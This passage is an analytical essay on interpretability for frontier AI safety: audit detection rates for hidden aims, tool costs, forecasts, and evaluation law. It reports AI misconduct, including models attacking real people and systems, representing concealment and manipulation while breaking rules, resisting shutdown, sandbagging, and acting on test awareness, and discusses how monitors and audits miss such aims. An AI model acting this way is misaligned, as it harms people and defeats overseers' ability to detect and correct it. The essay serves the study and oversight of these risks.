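Hendrycks and Hiscott's central argument is about compression. A large model can take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in their head might take up a few kilobytes, so the explanation has to leave out almost everything. If a short list of mechanisms could account for what a model does, programmers might have been able to write the list themselves, without training a model. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare models with other complex systems such as the weather, which forecasters don't study by tracking individual molecules.

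They also point to the field's record. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used to answer multiple-choice questions. When the researchers slightly changed the question format, their explanation only partly held.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach, which Hendrycks and others call representation engineering. Researchers contrast prompts to find directions in a model's activations, then use those directions to monitor or steer the model, as in the steering experiments on test awareness. They can do this without having to explain how the model's neurons produce the directions.

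The compression argument is strong against a complete account of a model, which would have to cover the roughly 286,000 neurons per token that inneratom-ai counted in a large model. It is much weaker against explanations of one behaviour, such as the 100-neuron grammar circuit. An explanation also doesn't have to be small enough for one person to understand if another AI model can search it and report the relevant part, although people then have to trust that model.

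The weather comparison helps their case less than it seems to. Conventional forecasts don't track single molecules, but they calculate the weather from the physics of air and water, which scientists worked out by studying the parts. Like probes, representation engineering also finds only what a researcher thought to look for.

Their preferred technique reads and changes activations, so they also aren't objecting to white-box methods in general. Developments since 2025 have largely supported their position on this point. The tools Anthropic now uses in audits, such as NLAs and the Jacobian lens, describe what an activation contains without explaining how the network computed it.

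### The case for long-term research

If both companies now favour quick results, somebody still has to do the slower work that later tools will depend on. A commenter under Google DeepMind's post argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would benefit the world, and he would have done worse if he had considered only projects likely to produce useful results within ten years.

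This is hard to test, since people remember the open-ended research that succeeded better than the research that failed. But a recent example from interpretability is Cammarata's return to studying single neurons. Much of the field had given up on them years earlier, and a team that chose projects by how well they did against simple baselines might never have gone back.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a related complaint about incentives. Researchers use extra resources to work with a model's internals, but others judge them against black-box methods that don't need those resources. Projects then survive by beating a baseline, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The paper gives NLAs as an example of a tool that fails in two ways, because a user can't trace which part of an activation led to a statement, and the statement may be invented.

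A third reason is that new kinds of model could make today's tools obsolete. Google DeepMind's researchers expect the field to move eventually to models that reason in activations rather than words, which would break chain-of-thought monitoring. They consider it a high priority to find a replacement, such as a way to translate that reasoning back into language. Researchers will have to start on this more than six months before they need it.

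Neither company has stopped long-term work. Lindsey's team continues to study how models think and how training generalises, and Google DeepMind's team still does some research out of curiosity. They disagree about how much of their effort should go to such work, and the right share depends on how soon very capable AI arrives. Research that takes ten years is worth far more to someone who expects the important decisions in 2045 than to someone who expects them in 2028.

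### Whether AI agents can close the gap

Interpretability has few researchers for the amount there is to explain. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worked on pragmatic interpretability. Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introducing a September 2025 interview with Nanda, said that hundreds of people worked on mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Amodei expects a single model to contain millions of circuits, and in 2025 his company's researchers were still finding them largely by hand.

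AI agents could in principle supply the missing labour, and already do some of it. Agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested at Goodfire, and Cammarata reports similar findings in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Sina says research agents at Anthropic have made early progress in locating the internal components behind some alignment problems. Google DeepMind's researchers want the field to invest in such agents now because they expect the agents to keep improving.

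The neuron descriptions suit automation because people can check them without trusting the agent, by testing whether each description predicts when its neuron will activate. An agent's account of why a model deceived someone is much harder to check, and an unreliable agent could produce thousands of plausible but wrong accounts. If the agent comes from the same training process as the model it is studying, it might even share the hidden aim it is supposed to find.

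Agents are also getting better at research in general. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. It used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, a rate that would multiply it by 16 over a full year. However, testers could score the results of these tasks, and much of interpretability still has no known correct answers to score against.

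The same agents also speed up the models that researchers are trying to understand. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that increasingly help to build their own successors. Suppose that, at today's pace, reliable interpretability would take six more years and very capable AI would take two. If agents make both kinds of research five times faster:

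| | At today's pace | Five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI arrives after | 2 years | 5 months |
| Reliable interpretability arrives after | 6 years | 14 months |
| Gap | 4 years | about 10 months |

Interpretability still comes second to AI development, and would come first only if it sped up more than three times as much. But the gap in calendar time is much shorter, so delaying AI development by one year would close it, compared with four years previously.

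Agents might speed up interpretability more than capabilities research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Extra labour helps less where compute is the bottleneck, and many interpretability experiments take little compute. But agents learn fastest where success is easy to score, and a model's capability is easier to score than the quality of an explanation. Developers can influence which field speeds up more by choosing how much agent time to give each.

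### How far falling costs help

Some tools work today but take too much compute for their intended use. Describing every token with an NLA takes about 500 times as much compute as running the model. If a developer were willing to use half as much compute on the NLA as on the model, the NLA would exceed that limit by a factor of about 1,000.

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If NLAs became cheaper at the same rate, the wait would be:

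years = log(1,000) ÷ log(13) ≈ 2.7

This gives a date of about August 2029. It assumes that Epoch AI's rate applies to interpretability and that the target stays fixed, but either assumption could be wrong. The rate includes the savings from replacing a large model with a smaller one that scores as well. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it reads, so a developer can't simply switch to a smaller verbalizer. The target also grows if models become larger or handle more text. The table shows how much both assumptions affect the date.

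| Yearly fall in the tool's cost | Target stands still | Amount to inspect triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 5-fold | 4.3 years | 13.5 years |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | Never |

Even the 2.7 years would apply only to a fixed amount of work, such as reading everything a 2026 model writes in a day at 2026 levels of use. By August 2029, hardly anyone would still depend on that model. For a new model, the developer would compare the NLA's cost with the cost of running that model. General improvements in chips and software make both cheaper, so the ratio would stay at 500 to 1. Only improvements to the tool itself, such as shorter descriptions or a smaller verbalizer that reads a larger model well, can lower that ratio.

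### Forecasts and deliberate delay

Whether a tool ready in 2029 or 2035 would be late depends on when advanced AI arrives, and forecasts differ by decades. According to Digg (November 2026), Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026).

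*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts for a broader milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) said 2047.

The next table compares these dates with August 2029, the date in the example, and with 2030 to 2035, when Amodei expects a dependable "MRI for AI".

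| Forecast of advanced AI | Tool affordable in August 2029 | Dependable diagnosis in 2030 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg: before 2028 | At least 19 months late | At least 2 to 7 years late |
| Hassabis: October 2028 to October 2029 | Between 10 months late and 2 months early | A few months to more than 6 years late |
| Superforecasters: 2047 | More than 17 years early | 12 to 17 years early |
| Experts: 2050 | More than 20 years early | 15 to 20 years early |

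The rows cover different milestones, so they aren't strictly comparable. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before AI solved a series of famous mathematical problems that autumn, and might give earlier dates now. But the forecasts differ so widely that the choice between them matters more than any plausible error in the cost estimate. Someone who agrees with Legg should put nearly all their effort into tools that already work.

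Interpretability tools that aren't ready when advanced AI arrives could still be useful before then. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that helping with the systems that come before superintelligence "would be enough to justify investment".

Developers can also push back the deadline by slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic will delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and use the time to improve security and alignment. Its smaller-scale research continues. The delay is much shorter than the year or two he had hoped export controls might gain.

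The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or at most half a day for each week that Anthropic waits. A delay by all the leading developers would presumably achieve more, since each one's main competitors would also be waiting.

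Two or three days make no difference to a method that is years away. Existing tools can be adapted in weeks, however, and six weeks is enough to prepare and test them before the next model exists. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. That would be long enough for the five weeks of adaptation and investigation in the earlier example. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, which would be too short unless its researchers had adapted their tools before the model finished training.

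## What the evidence can settle in a safety decision

A waiting period gives investigators time to examine a model. The developer may then have to use the results to decide whether to continue a training run, let its own staff use the model, sell it or withdraw it. In each of these decisions, finding a problem is a very different kind of evidence from failing to find one.

An auditor who finds signs that a model has a hidden aim can search the training data for the aim's source, test whether the model acts on the aim, or edit the supposed mechanism and see whether the behaviour changes.

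An auditor who finds nothing has no lead to check, so how far the clean result can be trusted depends on the audit's detection rate, which is the chance that the audit would have caught a hidden aim if the model had one.

### What a clean audit is worth

If an audit never raises a false alarm, the chance of a hidden aim after a clean result is:

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden harmful aim, so a model has a 10% chance of having one before it is audited. An audit with a detection rate of 15%, the top of the range in the 2026 auditing game, catches 15 of the 100. The other 985 models get a clean result, and 85 of those have a hidden harmful aim, so a clean result lowers the chance only from 10% to 8.6%. An audit with a detection rate of 90% would lower it to 1.1%.

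The weaker audit changes the decision only if the highest risk the developer will accept lies between 8.6% and 10%. A developer that would release a model at a 10% risk would also release it at 8.6%, and one that insists on 1% would refuse at both.

A clean audit also won't resolve a disagreement between people whose initial estimates differ widely. After a clean result from the 90% audit, someone who began with a 50% estimate that the model has a hidden aim would lower it to 9.1%, while someone who began at 1% would lower it to 0.1%. If a hidden aim were confirmed, both would agree that the model has one.

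The calculation needs a detection rate, which auditors can measure only on models whose aims they already know. If an audit catches the planted aim in all of 29 test models, auditors can be 95% confident that its detection rate is at least 90%, because an audit with a lower rate would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take 299 models without a miss. A large developer could probably produce 29 test models, since it can plant the aims by fine-tuning copies of one model, but the result would apply only to aims like the planted ones. The 15% figure is weaker evidence still, because it comes from a single planted motive in a single small model.

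### Buying assurance with compute

A developer with a weak audit could get as much assurance as it wanted by repeating the audit, if the runs were independent. If each run had a 15% chance of detecting a hidden aim, ten runs would all miss it only 20% of the time, so ten clean results would lower the chance that the model has one from 10% to 2.1%. Twenty-nine clean results would lower it to 0.1%.

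Repeated runs are seldom independent because they use the same tool on the same layer, and often the same AI agent, which tends to look in the same places. In the auditing game, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) trained on a later layer never revealed the planted motive, and more runs would not have helped.

Suppose that 40% of hidden aims leave no trace the tool can detect, and that each run catches a quarter of the others. One run still catches 15% of all hidden aims, but repeating it achieves much less:

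| Clean runs | Chance of a hidden aim if runs are independent | Chance if the tool can't detect 40% of aims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| 30 | 0.08% | 4.3% |

In the last column, no amount of compute spent on the first tool brings the chance below 4.3%. Ten runs bring it to 4.6%, and ten more would lower it only to 4.3%. A different method that caught 30% of all hidden aims, including 30% of those the first tool can't detect, would lower it from 4.6% to 3.3%. After the first few runs, a developer should therefore spend its compute on a second method.

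Repetition also produces false alarms. If each run has a 5% chance of raising one on a sound model, ten independent runs have a 40% chance of raising at least one. Even if the weak audit were run only once per model, just a quarter of its alarms would be correct, since 1,000 models would produce 15 real alarms and 45 false ones. An audit's budget therefore has to include the staff who investigate its alarms.

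### What developers have done with the evidence

Anthropic's audits are the main public examples of using evidence from a model's internals in a release assessment. For Claude Opus 4.6, the NLA's lead on the Russian replies pointed Anthropic to faulty training data it could repair, and signs of unstated test awareness gave it a reason to trust the behavioural tests less. Anthropic released the model, and there is no public sign that either finding put the release in doubt.

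Anthropic did hold back Claude Mythos Preview, which makes it a more interesting case. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the company's assessment, reports that Anthropic's interpretability tools regularly found representations of concealment and manipulation while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of either. But Anthropic says it decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. *Overview*, from the same set of summaries, specifies cybersecurity. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, explains that the model could have given attackers previously unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software. Anthropic would probably have made the same decision without examining the model's internals.

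Interpretability had a more direct role in an earlier decision about Mythos Preview. Before Anthropic made the model available in its internal agentic tools, a team that included interpretability researchers had 24 hours for alignment testing. That is enough time to run tools that already work on the model, but not to develop new ones or investigate a puzzling result.

The readings that linked Mythos 5.2's choices to its awareness of being tested should make its good audit results less reassuring. Anthropic nevertheless sells the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the difference between the previous versions was that Fable had added classifiers. Such classifiers can stop customers from misusing a model, but they can't remove a hidden aim.

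OpenAI has disclosed more about monitoring than about how evidence from inside the model affects release decisions. The clearest case of a decision rule that uses such evidence is its monitoring for break-ins, where a suspicious activation score can eventually lead staff to pause the activity. When OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become much harder to monitor, it disclosed the problem and released the model.

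Google DeepMind's experiments with probes influenced which misuse filters Google added to Gemini, but the investigation of Gemini's apparent resistance to being shut down didn't use the model's internals.

Evidence from model internals has changed repairs, filters and monitoring. But there seems to be no public example of a developer cancelling a release because of an interpretability finding.

### Explaining incidents

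After an incident, investigators know that something went wrong and need to find out why. In 2026 Claude models attacked real people and systems, and Anthropic had to explain this to Congress. In its letter, the company wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei agreed the company could have handled the matter better.

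A misconfigured test can explain how an agent reached real systems, but not why it attacked them. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 reported that interpretability analyses showed the model was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive.

These findings are compatible, because a model may represent an action as forbidden and still represent the victims as imaginary. Investigators therefore need separate evidence about whether the model represented the action as allowed and whether it represented the targets as real. If the model mistook real targets for simulations, its developer might train it to check before acting, but the developer has a much stronger reason to restrict a model that represented them as real.

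A reading can make one explanation more likely without settling the question. Suppose investigators think an agent was equally likely to have believed its target was real or simulated. Suppose an NLA's description mentions a real victim 60% of the time when the agent believes the target is real, and 20% of the time when it doesn't, because NLAs can produce false details. One description mentioning a real victim would then raise the probability that the agent believed the target was real from 50% to 75%. That might justify suspending the model while investigators look further, but it would be poor grounds for telling Congress that the question was settled.

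There is no public sign that a reading of a model's internals prompted the company to correct its letter.

### Who can look inside a model

Outsiders who want to check a developer's conclusions usually can't repeat the tests. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, cites research showing that developers typically limit outside evaluators to sending a model inputs and reading its outputs. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it acknowledged that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance. Uuk argues that METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning. That may be right, but access would not have guaranteed detection, because investigators in the UK institute's sandbagging game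 could read the activations and still failed to identify the sandbagging models reliably.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise their evaluation teams "as appropriate" access to activations, gradients (which show how small internal changes to the model would affect its output) and the raw scores for possible next tokens. They also promise adequate compute, engineering support and time. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations.

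Signatories must extend these terms to independent outside evaluators and have them test the model. A signatory can skip outside testing only if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires evaluators to minimise the risk that a model deceives them, which could lead them to examine its internals, but it doesn't require anyone to use an interpretability tool or measure the tool's detection rate. Its glossary includes "transparency-increasing techniques" among the ways to make an evaluation rigorous. The example it gives is written reasoning that evaluators can read and that represents the model's inner workings. Such reasoning has become harder to obtain since 2025. A developer could also cite the words "as appropriate" to argue that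 an evaluator doesn't need the activations at all.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Its power to evaluate models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand a model's weights and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while the model runs. This presumably covers reading activations and steering with them. The Commission can also make a developer turn off logging of the evaluation, which helps keep the tests secret.

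Evaluators also need compute. Suppose a developer spent $500 million on compute to train a model. If the percentages from the earlier 27-billion-parameter example held for this one, building the tools would cost roughly:

| Tool | Share of training compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with a million latents, one layer | 0.02% | $100,000 |
| Reinforcement stage of training an NLA, one layer | Up to 0.09% | Up to $450,000 |
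| Sparse autoencoders with a million latents on every layer | 1.4% | $7 million |

Using a finished tool would cost much less. To describe 50 tokens in each of 10,000 transcripts, an NLA would generate 250 million tokens, which would cost $5,000 at an assumed price of $20 per million.

A well-funded evaluator could pay for a single-layer tool, but few evaluators have machines that can run a frontier model, and every extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. Evaluators could more practically work on the developer's chips. They could also borrow the developer's tools, which would avoid most of the cost. To check that the tools work, they could plant an aim in a copy of the model and see whether the tools detect it.

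### Putting evaluators inside companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can examine models before its staff start using them, and the weights don't have to leave the company. OpenAI already has outside assessors working this way. In his November 2026 outline for legislation, Amodei proposed evaluators inside all frontier companies, mandatory risk assessments, and outside testing.

The most ambitious bill in Congress, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators in AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other bills that have not become law, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, which would instead rely on independent verification organisations.

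In the meantime, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have made a smaller commitment, agreeing with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published list of commitments doesn't specify whether auditors may examine weights or activations. An auditor who sees only the developer's summary can check its reasoning but can't discover what the developer's tools missed.

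There are good arguments for having government staff do the assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that because there are only about five frontier companies, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But it also warns about limited capacity. Under the framework it reviewed, a developer could release its model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline, so an understaffed agency would have little power.

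Private evaluators can add capacity, but someone has to pay them. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the developer. Under the EU code's stricter test, an evaluator is independent only if it has no financial dependence on the developer.

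Independent evaluation is especially hard to arrange in interpretability because so few people can do the work. Goodfire is one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, and OpenAI explored buying it. For EU evaluations, Uuk proposed letting people move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, with tighter rules on past employment after that. This seems a reasonable compromise, provided evaluators publish their interests, because excluding every expert with industry ties today might leave nobody who could operate the tools.

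### Public funding

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to lead it with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. The plan had no budget of its own.

Later proposals have concentrated on evaluation. A 2026 House discussion draft would give CAISI a legal basis and funding to develop voluntary standards and evaluate frontier systems, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Anthropic asks governments and industry, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, to ensure that independent evaluators have funding and enough access to frontier models. Such funding could equally pay for interpretability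 work or behavioural tests.

The case for public funding is that companies have little reason to pay for tools that help outsiders find fault with them. Academic researchers can develop methods on large open models such as Kimi K3, and an evaluator with its own tools depends less on the company it is examining. The case against is that AI companies can already afford to fund the research and have the models that most need studying. A government programme might also spend years on a method that the field then abandons. The same money could hire more government evaluators, who are useful whichever tools turn out to work.

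A shared collection of models with planted aims would avoid much of this risk. Researchers could use it to measure the detection rate of any method, including future ones. Every developer would benefit from the collection but would prefer that someone else pay for it, which is a standard reason for public funding. The organisers would have to keep some models secret and replace them regularly, or developers would tune their tools to the known answers.

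### Required testing

Governments could also require developers to examine their models' internals. In his 2025 essay, Amodei opposed this for the time being because the practice was so new that nobody knew what a law should require. He preferred requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, including any use of interpretability before release.

His caution looks sensible in retrospect. A law written in 2024 might well have required sparse autoencoders, but by March 2025 Google DeepMind had found that simple probes did better on practical tasks. Under such a law, developers would have had to keep paying for the weaker method while better ones became available.

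A badly designed requirement could also make interpretability readings less reliable. If regulators reward clean results, a developer has a reason to examine the layer or use the tool that reveals the fewest problems. It might even train the model until the tool stops detecting a problem, without removing the underlying cause.

The argument for a requirement is that only developers can inspect an unreleased model, and competition gives them a reason to skip anything that delays a launch. The compute needed for a single-layer tool is a minor obstacle. Regulators could require developers to publish what they examined, how often the same audit catches planted aims, and what they did about each alarm. Developers could use any tool, but readers would be able to see that a clean result is weak evidence if the audit's detection rate hasn't been measured.

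These tools need less compute for smaller models, but smaller companies can still fairly complain about the staff an audit requires. A company with 20 employees can't easily spare two of them. Anthropic's proposal would exempt most such companies. According to Quartz (2026), it would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending.

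The EU relies more on compute, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The code's chairs wrote it for about 5 to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed that threshold. Small firms that sign the code can ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluations. Exempting these firms altogether would be simpler, but as training becomes cheaper, a small firm may be able to build a model as dangerous as today's largest.

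### Release conditions

Some people want to go further and make release depend on what the tools find. If regulators approved models because an audit found no problems, an audit with a 15% detection rate could do more harm than good. It would remove very little of the risk, and customers and the developer's own staff might relax other precautions because the model had official approval. Supporters can reply that a strict condition would force companies to improve their tools, but it would have that effect only if it set a required detection rate, and nobody can yet measure that rate for aims that arise naturally.

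A rule under which an alarming reading triggers an investigation is easier to justify. The developer would have to confirm or explain the finding by other means before releasing the model. This suits interpretability, which is best at supplying leads, because the tools don't have to catch everything and a false alarm causes a delay, not a ban.

A ban needs much stronger evidence. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A description that suggests a hidden aim would rarely meet this standard, because it doesn't show what the model would do or when. The strict standard protects companies from having a product blocked over a false alarm. But Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*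 that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

Under the SAFE AI Act draft, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This leaves more room for both evidence from a model's internals and mistakes. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the sponsors describe this emergency power more narrowly, as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

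The timing of an audit matters as much as the standard. An earlier House draft would have required private audits twice a year, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. GPT-6 Astra had a successor in under three months, so a model could be released and replaced between two audits. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test each model before it is used, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to take effect. Even if Congress had passed the Act in December 2026, those measures would not have started until mid-2028.
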